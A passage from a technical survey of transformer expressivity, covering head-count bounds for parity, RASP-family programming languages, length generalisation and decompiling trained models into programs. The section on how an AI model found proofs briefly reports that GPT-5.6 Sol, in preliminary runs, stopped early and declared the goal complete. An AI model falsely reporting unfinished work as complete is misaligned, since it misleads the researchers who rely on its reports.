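Rajaraman and colleagues gave a more direct proof for parity by extending the argument for XOR. With $k$ heads and $k+1$ bits, each term of the polynomial is a product of $k$ factors that each depend on at most one bit, so every term misses at least one bit. Suppose we sum the polynomial over all inputs, with a plus sign for inputs with an even number of ones and a minus sign for the rest. The sum is zero, because flipping a bit that a term misses changes the sign but not the term's value. But if the polynomial computed parity, the signed values would all have the same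 sign and could not add up to zero.

The same method shows that one attention-only layer needs at least $k$ heads for $k$-hop induction, the chained look-ups of the previous section, whatever its width and precision. For a single hop, this gives a lower bound of only one head. The bound of Sanford and colleagues is much stronger in that case, but it assumes limited precision.

These constructions need very precise arithmetic. In Rajaraman and colleagues' construction for parity, which uses ten heads for ten bits, individual heads contribute amounts as large as about 750,000. On an input with seven ones, these nearly cancel, leaving a score of about 0.00000003. Getting the sign right takes roughly 14 significant digits, and ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven. Other weights may need less precision. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that finite precision is always enough for a function that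 $k$ heads can compute, but their general upper bound on the number of bits needed is exponentially large. Their bound on width is more practical. If a model may assign any vector to each combination of token and position, $k$ heads never need a width of more than $2k+1$.

### Four results and their assumptions

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity at every length, even with an MLP. In 2026, several groups showed how the size must grow, but they made different assumptions about the input vectors and about the function that turns the heads' output into an answer.

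*Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) allows this final function to be a ratio of polynomials. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) uses a single polynomial and gives the model no information about positions.

| Work | Input vectors | Final function | Result for $n$-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | any vector for each bit at each position | ratio of polynomials of degree at most $p$ | heads × $p$ must be at least $n/4$ |
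| Hsu and Xu | no position information | polynomial of degree $D$ | heads × $D$ must be at least $n$, and this is enough |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | any vector for each bit at each position in the lower bound, token plus position in the construction | linear | exactly $n$ heads |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | token plus position | linear | exactly $n$ heads |

With a linear final function, $D$ is 1 and the last three results agree. Hsu and Xu also obtained the exact count for all symmetric functions. Viswanathan and colleagues add that position embeddings do not reduce this count, even though positions let a model treat the bits differently. A model without position information cannot compute functions that are not symmetric, such as the ten-bit example.

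The bound is on the product of heads and degree, so a more powerful final function can replace heads, and the results depend heavily on leaving out the MLP. The blog post noted that an MLP after the attention layer would let one head compute XOR. For longer strings, the counting circuit for parity described earlier also needs only one head, but its MLP has to grow with $n$. Hsu extended the lower bound to MLPs with bounded weights and a constant number of layers $\ell$, each with at most $m$ neurons. If the two answers must differ by a margin that shrinks no faster than a power of $n$, then the number of heads times $m^\ell$ must be at least close to $n$. We can therefore infer little from the head count alone about whether a real transformer can compute parity. The head count does limit what a linear probe can read from the attention output, which is what the researchers measured in the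 modular-addition model.

One head can also be insufficient when its output has to support several answers at once. Hsu and Xu consider a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$. A single head can let a linear classifier read off the smallest number by attending most to small numbers, or the largest by attending most to large ones. Two heads can do both with a width that grows only like $\log M$. Hsu and Xu proved that a single head serving both classifiers needs exponentially larger width or precision when $M$ is a large enough power of $n$. This is because, however the head assigns attention weights to the $M$ possible numbers, about $\sqrt{M}$ of them have weights that only rise or only fall as the numbers increase. Rising weights make the minimum hard to read, and falling weights make the maximum hard to read.

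An earlier paper by Tesfaye and colleagues, *Two (narrow) heads are better than (an arbitrarily wide) one* (2026), uses a task in which one token determines which of two others the model should output. One head cannot do this at any width, but two narrow heads can. Hsu and Xu point out that the impossibility proof requires the model to answer at a separate query token, and that the proof fails if the model can answer at the token that determines the output.

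None of the exact head counts applies to transformers with layer normalisation or more than one layer. Rajaraman and colleagues ask whether some function needs exponentially many heads in one layer but only a modest number in a few layers, and nobody has found such a function.

### How an AI model found the proofs

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived the theorems in Viswanathan and colleagues' paper. The researchers gave it a problem statement, a specification of the transformer and a single prompt with instructions to assume that a complete answer existed, keep a register of different approaches and work for at least eight hours before giving up. In preliminary runs with less detailed instructions, it had stopped early and declared the goal complete.

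The recorded run lasted 9 hours and 38 minutes, without web access or further human input. The model registered thirteen families of approaches and used Python to test its conjectures on small cases. It discarded those that failed and set aside those that still depended on an unproved step. By the end, it had the description in terms of fractions, the threshold-degree bound and the exact count for symmetric functions. When the researchers asked for formal proofs, it wrote them in Lean in another 22 minutes.

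The record also shows that the model wasted effort. It spent long periods monitoring stalled searches, repeated a wrong explanation before correcting it, and proposed a new bound that was weaker than one it already had.

The ten-bit function came from a separate search, which the researchers started because the main runs had produced no such example. Their first request was one line long, and the model found a 128-bit example in under seven minutes. They then asked for smaller examples that would be easy to prove in Lean.

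Humans chose the question and defined the model. Their problem statement gave XOR as the motivating example, listed threshold degree among the measures to compare, and included parity and symmetric functions among the cases to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had help finding the right classical concept, but nobody told it how that concept was related to the number of heads. The recorded run began 19 days after the date on Hsu and Xu's manuscript, but an earlier run had already produced the same results. The recorded run had access to neither the manuscript nor the earlier run's results.

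Hsu also used GPT-5.5 for part of the work on parity. It derived and wrote up the extension to MLPs from a draft of the rest of the note.

### What the Lean check covers

Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, verifies that each theorem follows from the definitions and the standard axioms of mathematics. To accept these theorems, a reader has to trust that the formal definitions and statements match the paper's descriptions of them, but does not have to trust GPT-5.6 Sol or follow its reasoning.

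A mistake in a definition can make a theorem true for the wrong reason. For example, Lean's mathematical library defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. If an error in the definition of the transformer meant that no model counted as correct, $H^*$ could be 0 for every function, and every upper bound would be trivially true. A Lean expert therefore compared each formal statement with its ordinary-language version. The researchers also chose which theorems to keep and reorganised the code so that others could read and reuse it.

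Formally checking the core of a proof also provides no evidence for the unchecked claims around it. *Power law graph attention* (2026), another paper on attention with Lean proofs, gives this warning and includes an appendix that lists which part of each result the kernel has checked and which part exists only in prose. In the work on head complexity, the Lean proofs cover the theorems about bits. The finding that parity can be read only poorly from single heads in the modular-addition model is a measurement, and an argument in ordinary language links it to the theorems.

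## Programming languages that describe what transformers compute

The exact head counts in the previous section allow different weights for every input length. A mechanism that works at every length needs a description that does not depend on the length, and a program provides one. For example, "Count the opening brackets up to position $i$" has a definite result on every string. Writing a mechanism as a program therefore makes a general claim, while a circuit diagram covers only the inputs that researchers tested.

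For a program to support a claim about what transformers can compute, its language may contain only operations that transformers can perform. Theorists have designed several such languages and proved how each relates to a particular type of transformer. If every program in a language compiles into a transformer, then writing a program for a function proves that a transformer can compute it. If every transformer of some type translates back into a program, then a function that has no program cannot be computed by any transformer of that type, which gives a lower bound. Neither direction shows that a given trained model runs a given program, which has to be established by analyzing the model's circuits.

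### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced the first of these languages, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Each ordinary variable holds one value per position. A program starts with the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on) and has three kinds of operation:

- Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.
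- Select compares a query at each position with the keys at all positions and marks the matches, as attention scores do.
- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does.

Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey", the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are 2, 1, 0, so the first position selects the last, the middle selects itself, and the last selects the first. Aggregate copies the selected tokens, which gives "yeh". The same two lines reverse a string of any length.

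A RASP program also gives an upper limit on the layers and heads that a task needs. Weiss and colleagues wrote a two-layer program that counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. They then trained a two-layer transformer on this task, with an extra penalty whenever its attention differed from the program's. It reached 99.9% accuracy with similar attention patterns. A transformer can therefore learn this program when trained with the attention penalty, but the experiment doesn't show that it would learn the program without it.

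RASP is too permissive for exact theorems about real transformers. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, point out that RASP allows any comparison between a query and a key, any computable function at each position, and hard attention shared equally among the selected positions. A program can then compute parity trivially by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd. *Tracr* (2023) compiles part of RASP into actual weights, but only up to a maximum input length. Later dialects have fewer operations, and theorists can match them exactly to a type of transformer.

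### B-RASP and hard attention

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) introduces B-RASP, a language that restricts every variable to true or false. An attention operation in B-RASP finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and reads a value there.

This is enough to solve a version of the induction task. In the string "a3b2b1a2c1a1c3", letters and digits alternate, and the program must replace each digit with the one that followed the same letter last time. The program first marks every position with the letter just before it, as the induction circuit does. At each digit, it then finds the rightmost earlier position with the same mark and reads the digit there. For example, it replaces the 2 in "a2" with 3, because the previous "a" was followed by 3.

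B-RASP programs and hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the same sets of strings when each head attends to a single position, masking prevents a position from attending to itself, and there are no position embeddings. A transformer can be translated into a program because hard attention copies only one vector at a time. If $M$ different vectors can enter a layer, each output depends on the position's own vector and at most one other, so at most $M(M+1)$ different vectors can leave it. A vocabulary of ten tokens gives at most 110 vectors after one layer and 12,210 after two, however long the input. A program can therefore track the possible vectors with a fixed number of true-or-false variables.

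These programs recognise exactly the star-free languages, which can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. Repetitions of "ab" form a star-free language. The strings with an odd number of ones do not, so no transformer of this type can compute parity, whatever its depth or width.

Small changes to the assumptions alter the result. If every head lets a position attend to itself, as in real models, a B-RASP-type transformer cannot tell "ab" from "aab", so it no longer recognises repetitions of "ab". Adding sine and cosine position embeddings with rational frequencies extends the power of B-RASP-type transformers to every regular language in AC0, which still excludes parity.

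The theorem doesn't cover softmax attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax can simulate most kinds of hard attention using position encodings or other techniques, so constructions for hard attention often carry over to softmax. Lower bounds do not, because softmax can also average over the whole input. The cookbook by Yang and colleagues lists which type of attention each of its building blocks needs. Uniform averaging works with softmax but not with attention to a single position. It lists only hard attention for copying the preceding token.

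### C-RASP and counting

Yang and Chiang based their language, C-RASP, on averaging. A program can count the positions so far at which a condition holds, add and subtract counts, and compare them. This program recognises balanced brackets of one type:

```
L(i) = number of "(" up to position i
R(i) = number of ")" up to position i
V(i) = L(i) < R(i)
N(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where V(j) is true
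D(i) = N(i) = 0 and L(i) = R(i)
```

V marks a violation, where more brackets have closed than opened. The string is balanced if D is true at its last position. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because of the violation at position 3:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | false | false | true | false |
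| N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | false | true | false | false |

Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer that works at every length, with ordinary masking and no position encodings. A head that gives every position the same score computes $L(i)/(i+1)$, where $L(i)$ is the number of "(" tokens up to position $i$ and the extra 1 comes from a start token. At position 3, counts of 1 and 2 become 1/4 and 2/4, which the model can still compare because they have the same denominator. Without the start token, the average would be 1 after "(", "((" and "(((", so the model couldn't compute how many brackets were open.

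Yang and Chiang could translate a transformer into C-RASP only if it rounds every number to a fixed number of bits. But such a transformer cannot run all C-RASP programs, because an attention weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero when the input length $n$ is large. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) obtained an exact match between transformers and C-RASP by rounding each attention head's result but not the large sums inside attention.

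Two more papers describe transformers that also round inside attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) matches them to a temporal logic whose only operator tests whether something was true earlier. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that this logic is equivalent to positive C-RASP, which can count only up to fixed thresholds.

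| Language | Matching transformers | Example it can express | Example it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-RASP | attention to one position, strict masking | the last symbol other than "e" is "b" | more a's than b's |
| C-RASP | softmax, fixed precision except inside attention | more a's than b's | the last symbol other than "e" is "b" |
| Positive C-RASP | softmax, fixed precision throughout | at least five a's | more a's than b's |

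All three matches assume no position encodings and hold in both directions. B-RASP and C-RASP can each express something the other cannot. For the "e" task, B-RASP needs only one operation, which finds the rightmost symbol other than "e" and checks whether it is "b". Yet trained transformers struggle to do this perfectly on long inputs, while they learn majority easily. A short B-RASP program is therefore poor evidence that a transformer will learn a task.

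### One layer for each level of counting

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* translates between C-RASP programs and transformers while preserving depth, so each level of nested counting in a program corresponds to one layer. Two layers are enough for the bracket program, which has depth 2 because N counts violations and each violation is a comparison of counts.

Yang and colleagues also proved that each extra layer adds power. They used strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aabbba", which has three blocks. A C-RASP-type transformer with $k+1$ layers can recognise the strings with exactly $k+1$ blocks, but one with $k$ layers cannot.

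To see why, we can draw a string as a path on a grid, with a step right for each "a" and a step up for each "b". Each innermost comparison of counts, such as $2\,\#a \le 3\,\#b$, divides the grid along a straight line. A program has a fixed number of these lines, so the grid contains arbitrarily large rectangles that no line crosses. While the path stays inside one of these rectangles, the results of the innermost comparisons don't change, so constants can replace them, which lowers the program's depth by one. Repeating this step leaves a program of depth 1, which can count the a's and b's in the part of the string inside the last rectangle but cannot detect their order. It therefore cannot distinguish "ba" from "ab" there, although swapping them changes the number of blocks.

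In the experiments, transformers predicted which symbols could come next in a string of this kind. This is slightly easier than recognition, and the theory predicts that $k$ layers can handle $k+2$ blocks but not $k+3$. One-layer models scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four. Three-layer models scored 100% on five and 37% on six. Deep models matched the theory less closely. Ten-layer models scored only 62% on 12 blocks, although weights that can handle 12 blocks exist.

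Unlike the bounds for chains of look-ups, this depth bound has a positive half that uses the same weights at every input length. The bound also extends to several common position encodings, with a different test language.

### The length-generalisation conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a version of RASP that strictly limits how programs can use positions. The paper's central conjecture is that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. Nobody could prove the conjecture as stated, partly because RASP-L had no complete formal definition.

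In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of it for an idealised learner. For each context length $n$, the learner sees the correct answer on every input of length up to $n/2$. It then picks the simplest, or nearly the simplest, transformer in a certain class that reproduces those answers exactly. The measure of simplicity adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends only on position, but leaves out width.

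The theorem applies to any function that a single idealised transformer computes at all lengths, provided that the transformer's position encodings repeat with a fixed period and any other attention based on position stays within a fixed distance. For such a function, once $n$ is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct up to length $n$. This covers every C-RASP program, even with added operations such as checking whether position $i$ is even or reading the previous token.

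The proof uses the fact that the correct algorithm has some fixed complexity, so the learner never needs to pick one that is much more complex. This leaves finitely many candidates. Each wrong candidate fails on some string, and once the training strings are long enough to include one such string for each, only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem explains why copying a string with repeated tokens differs from copying one without them. If no token repeats, as in "d b a c", an induction head is enough, because the token just written has only one successor in the original. In "a b a c", the token "a" has two successors. Checking the two most recent tokens would resolve this example, but longer strings can repeat longer passages, and the allowed mechanisms look back only a fixed distance.

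Huang and colleagues proved that no such mechanism can copy arbitrary strings. Suppose Alice has the first half of the input and Bob has the second. With these limits on positions, the keys fall into a fixed number of groups, so Alice can send Bob one total per group. The totals take at most $C \log N$ bits for some constant $C$, whereas copying $N$ arbitrary bits requires $N$. With $C = 20$ and $N = 1{,}000$, Alice would send about 200 bits, but Bob would need 1,000. The INDEX argument for induction heads covered only one layer, but this one holds for any fixed number of layers. The same method shows that no such mechanism can add numbers of unlimited length.

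Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. As predicted, the models generalised when copying strings without repeats and had trouble when tokens repeated. They also generalised on the 13 of 17 regular languages that have a program in the extended C-RASP, and failed on the four that provably have none, including parity. These are good predictions, but the researchers chose the training settings partly by accuracy on lengths up to 100, so only inputs longer than 100 tokens give an independent test.

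The main weakness is the idealised learner. Real training uses a sample of strings, does not search all transformers for the simplest, and may stop at a poor solution. In the case with 62% accuracy on 12 blocks, a program exists but training did not fully reach it. Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation already favours weak attention between distant positions, which makes their measure of simplicity more plausible, but they do not prove that gradient descent behaves like their learner. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), a newer language called C\*-RASP has a similar guarantee, which also relies on an idealised learner.

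### Can transformers multiply counts?

C-RASP may also be too weak. Its programs can test linear conditions on counts, such as $\#a > 2\,\#b$, but Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that softmax transformers can test any polynomial condition on the counts, without masking or position encodings.

Their construction multiplies by averaging. Let $n$ be the number of symbols, followed by an end marker. To compute the square of $\#a$, a first head gives every position the value $y = \#a/(n+1)$. An MLP keeps $y$ wherever the token is "a" and replaces it with zero elsewhere. A second head averages the results, which gives

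$$\frac{\#a \cdot y}{n+1} = \frac{(\#a)^2}{(n+1)^2}.$$

Further layers produce higher powers. This doesn't contradict the equivalence with C-RASP, because the transformers in that theorem round each head's result to a fixed number of bits, while this construction needs precision that grows with $n$.

Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers to decide whether $\#b \le (\#a)^k$, for $k$ from 1 to 5. The transformers trained on strings of up to 500 symbols and were 94% to 97% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. They conclude that C-RASP captures only part of what transformers learn efficiently.

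The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy suggests. For $k = 5$, a string of 501 to 1,000 symbols meets the condition exactly when it contains at least four a's, which C-RASP can easily check. For $k = 2$, the minimum number of a's rises only from 22 to 32 over the same lengths. A model could therefore score well by applying a rough cutoff to the number of a's, without computing a power. The theorem shows that C-RASP underestimates what softmax transformers can express, but a convincing test of learning would need longer strings that barely meet or barely miss the condition.

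### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't give the length at which generalisation begins. For a learner that sees every string up to some length, that point depends on how long strings can get before two different programs first disagree. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that for one-layer C-RASP programs with constants of at most $T$, seeing strings up to a length of order $T^2$ is enough.

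With two layers, no computable bound exists. Yang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on length bounds, proved this by showing that C-RASP can check a multiplication if the string sets it out in the right order. For example, this string represents $2 \times 3 = 6$, with spaces added for readability:

```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. A program can check that the blocks come in this order, that at every "y" the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's, and that at every "Y" the number of z's equals the number of Z's. These are all linear comparisons, but together they ensure that the number of z's is the product of the numbers of x's and y's.

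Yang and colleagues could join such strings to write a program that accepts some string if and only if a given system of polynomial equations has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every system, which is the result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. If someone could compute a limit on the length of the shortest accepted string, an algorithm could decide the question by trying every string up to that length, so no such limit can be computed. This result concerns the worst program of a given size and doesn't affect simple tasks such as majority, which the one-layer bound covers.

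*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives finite bounds for some one- and two-layer transformers. These bounds don't contradict the results about C-RASP, because the transformers they cover have Lipschitz functions at each position, which rules out the sudden jumps that C-RASP comparisons seem to need.

Computable bounds also exist for transformers with fixed precision throughout, but they are exponential in the size of the model. For example, a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits can accept exactly the strings with at least $2^p$ a's. With 16 bits, no string shorter than 65,536 tokens distinguishes it from a model that rejects everything. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise proves that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. It also gives bounds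 for learners that see only a sample.

In principle, a bound of this kind could turn a circuit finding into a theorem. If a program compiles into a transformer of the same type as the trained model, and the two agree on every string up to the bound, then they agree at every length. But there are about $10^{30}$ binary strings of length 100, so testing them all would take far too long. A usable proof would have to rely on the model's internal mechanism.

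### Short programs and long translations

Translating between programs and equivalent transformers can be far more demanding in one direction than in the other. Compiling a program into a transformer takes few resources. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes a construction that compiles a C-RASP program with 100 variables into a transformer with a width of about 200, and a more compact encoding might allow a smaller width.

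Translating a transformer into a program can produce a very large program. In B-RASP, rewriting the attention conditions so that each depends only on the position being read can make a program exponentially longer. The known translation from fixed-precision transformers to positive C-RASP also produces programs of exponential size. It is an open question whether a polynomial-size translation exists.

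Programs can also become long because the language lacks an operation that attention performs easily. C-RASP, when extended with an operation that reads the previous token, can express versions of the induction task over a fixed vocabulary by counting how often each possible pair of adjacent tokens has occurred. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this straightforward method needs 2.5 billion counts, while an induction head uses the same matrices for every token. An equivalence theorem can therefore guarantee that a program exists for a trained model even if the program is too long for researchers to read.

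## Extracting programs from trained transformers

The translation theorems in the previous section do not show whether training produces the short programs that theorists write by hand. To find out, researchers have tried to recover programs from the weights of trained models.

### Compiled models and constrained models

The 2023 compiler *Tracr* turns RASP programs into weights. Researchers can use the resulting models to test interpretability tools because they know which program a tool should find. But compiled models look little like trained ones. Sun and Toneva point out that compiled models have only hard attention and often contain more layers than they need. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) tried to recover the programs from such models, but a method that works on compiled weights may not work on trained ones.

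Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained models under constraints that allow them to be converted directly into Python code. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, each head matches positions by a yes-or-no rule, and each MLP is a lookup table. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible rules and gradually narrows each mixture to a single rule. The method performed worse on longer inputs, and for many tasks it failed to find a perfect program even though the researchers could write one by hand.

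Forcing the choices can also destroy what a model has learned. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such a model to add numbers. Partway through training, with its choices still soft, the model solved 90.5% of the problems, but the program extracted at that point solved 14%. A program learned under these constraints is also poor evidence about what ordinary transformers do.

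### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from normally trained models in the style of GPT-2. They translate each model into a new dialect called D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". A D-RASP program begins with two variables, token and pos. At each position, they hold a vector with a 1 in the slot for that token or position and zeros elsewhere. D-RASP keeps RASP's element-wise operations, changes select and aggregate, and adds project:

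- Select scores each pair of positions as $q_i^{\top} A\, k_j$, where $q$ and $k$ are variables and $A$ is a matrix written into the program.
- Aggregate adds up such scores, applies softmax and averages a variable with the resulting weights.
- Project multiplies a variable by a matrix to produce logits.

D-RASP uses softmax, which makes it closer to real transformers than B-RASP, which reads one position at a time, or C-RASP, which only counts. But if D-RASP programs round their results, use only certain matrix entries and don't use positions, they compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

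Huang and colleagues proved that a GPT-2-style transformer is equivalent to a D-RASP program if its layer normalisation is linear, meaning that dividing by a constant instead of the standard deviation would not change the model's outputs. The program can then be derived directly from the weights.

The proof extends the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues. The residual stream starts as $x_i = E\,\text{token}_i + P\,\text{pos}_i$, where $E$ and $P$ hold the token and position embeddings. A first-layer attention score therefore splits into four terms:

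$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \text{token}_i^{\top}(E^{\top} W_{QK} E)\,\text{token}_j + \text{token}_i^{\top}(E^{\top} W_{QK} P)\,\text{pos}_j + \text{pos}_i^{\top}(P^{\top} W_{QK} E)\,\text{token}_j + \text{pos}_i^{\top}(P^{\top} W_{QK} P)\,\text{pos}_j$$

Each term becomes one select line. The rows and columns of the matrices in brackets stand for tokens or positions, so a reader can see directly which tokens attend to which. The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions. An MLP is not linear, so it becomes a single element-wise operation on all the variables computed so far. Repeating this for every layer gives the whole program.

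The program is exact but very long. For a model with four layers of four heads that finds the most frequent letter in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. Each variable can enter the next layer directly or through one of the four heads, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into parts with one input each, which doubles the number again. Two variables thus become 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the last layer, each head compares each of 2,000 variables with every other, which takes about four million select lines per head. If the MLPs stay whole, as in the theorem, the same formula gives a total of about 332,000 lines.

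### Pruning and substitution

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the long program by pruning the transformer's connections first. They attach a gate to each connection between components, which either keeps the connection or replaces what it carries with a constant. Gradient descent sets the gates, with penalties for each connection kept and for any change in the model's output probabilities. It also sets the constants that make layer normalisation linear. Once most connections have been removed, the method splits the remaining ones into separate paths, prunes those paths, and then prunes individual select lines.

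Next, it tries to replace the learned matrices and functions with simple ones from a library. The identity matrix, for example, means "the key equals the query", and a shifted identity matrix means "the key is one position before the query". It keeps a substitution only if the program still agrees closely enough with the model. In the published programs, library operations replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from plots, although most of the matrices are small and have labelled rows and columns.

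Huang and colleagues measure agreement by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that matters for the task. They call a decompilation successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%.

### Which models they could decompile

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. The models had one, two or four layers and were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150 tokens, kept the model that generalised best for each task, and required its program to match it over the whole range.

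| Tasks | Best model on longer inputs | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | failed | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | failed | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying strings with repeated tokens, all of which C-RASP provably cannot express.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. It averages all the tokens with equal attention, uses the average as the logits, and applies softmax. This is the majority construction from the start of the report, with one slot per letter. The 56-line program from a one-layer model for the same task shrank to the same three lines.

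Programs also seem more stable than circuits. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on this task from different random starts. Pruning left seven different circuits, but all ten models decompiled to the same program, because a program does not record which head or layer carries out a step. Other tasks were less uniform, and the seven models they decompiled for one copying task gave four different programs.

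### The copying program

In one task, the model reads a list of distinct numbers, such as "14 23 6 9", then a separator, and has to write the list again. Apart from some special handling of the separator and the end of the list, the extracted program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, k == q)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
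```

The first two lines mark each position with the token before it. Suppose the model has already written "14 23" after the separator. The current token is 23, and only the position that holds 6 has the mark 23. The program copies the 6 and predicts it. After the last number, the bias favours the end marker.

This is the induction circuit, which Huang and colleagues' method found without searching for it specifically. The program matched the two-layer model it was extracted from on 94% of inputs. One select line in the program covers every position where the relevant pair might occur, whereas a standard circuit for this task would connect the prediction to each of those positions separately.

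A harder version of the task allows repeated tokens as long as no pair of neighbours repeats, so the model has to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs from a single training run. At step 3,300, the model scored the two matches separately and added the scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and a head compared those combinations. Accuracy hardly changed between the two checkpoints. Anyone describing the model's mechanism would therefore need to specify the checkpoint.

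### A bracket program

Another model handled brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each step, it had to list the symbols that could come next. Its program has one attention step, which averages all the tokens equally and so gives the shares of a's, b's and start tokens. An element-wise operation then applies three rules:

- "a" may come next if the share of a's minus the share of b's is less than four times the share of start tokens.
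- "b" may come next if there are more a's than b's.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

| Input so far | Start | a | b | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
| a a a a b | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | a, b |
| a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a, end |

There is always exactly one start token, so dividing the difference between the other two shares by the start token's share gives the nesting depth.

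The rules rely on the input being valid. On the invalid string "ba", they would allow the string to end, because the shares are equal. The C-RASP bracket program in the previous section needed a second level of counting to catch such violations. This model did not need one because it was given only valid strings.

No library function fitted the MLP, so Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from samples of its inputs and outputs. Turning the program into a theorem about this model would require proving that the MLP follows the rules on every possible combination of shares. This gets harder as strings grow, because neighbouring depths differ by only $1/n$ in a string of $n$ tokens.

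### How much a matching program proves

A match accuracy of 94% means that the copying program and its model disagree on some inputs even at the tested lengths. Even perfect agreement on a sample would not prove that the two are equivalent. Lee and colleagues used a type of constrained model introduced by Friedman and colleagues, and trained it to count how often each value occurs in a short list. The extracted program was right on every sampled test, but a verifier found that it answers 6 for a list of seven 4s. The code counts the seven 4s correctly but cannot output "7", because that answer never appeared in the training data.

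Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values from an alphabet of six. It failed on 42 of them, or one in 8,000, and in each of those lists one value occurred six or seven times. After they added such lists to the training data, five retrained models were right on every input. Exhaustive checking amounts to a proof for a domain this small, but it is impossible when inputs can be any length.

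In D-RASP, the substitutions extend the program to inputs of any length. GPT-2-style models have one learned vector for each position up to a fixed maximum, so they cannot read longer inputs. The rule "attend to the position before" applies at every length only because the researchers replaced a finite table of scores with a formula. They also multiplied the library matrices by 10,000, which makes attention almost perfectly hard. The trained model's attention may be softer and could spread out on long inputs where the program's does not. The cleaned-up program can therefore serve as a construction that proves claim B for the task, even though the trained model may fail on long inputs.

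One of Huang and colleagues' tests shows how this can happen. They took six models that were almost perfect on the training lengths but poor on longer inputs, and tried to find programs that matched them on inputs up to length 50 only. This time, three of the six decompiled. Their short programs matched them on every training length but stopped matching on longer inputs, where layer normalisation began to matter.

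The standard criterion requires a program to reproduce a model's behaviour on long inputs, including its errors, so models that fail on long inputs are harder to decompile. This explains only part of the correlation between decompiling and generalising, because decompilation failed for the other three models even on short inputs.

### Why decompilation can fail

Huang and colleagues interpret their failure to extract programs from non-generalising models as a finding about those models. This is plausible for parity, addition and unrestricted copying, where theory gives independent reasons to expect no short program. But the method also failed on five models that generalised to longer inputs, because linear layer normalisation changed their behaviour too much. One of them handled brackets nested three deep and was right on every test. A short program for that task exists, since changing the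 four to a three in the rules above produces one. Another handled binary strings without three 0s in a row, which requires looking back only two tokens. Either these models solved easy tasks in a complicated way, or the method missed a simple mechanism.

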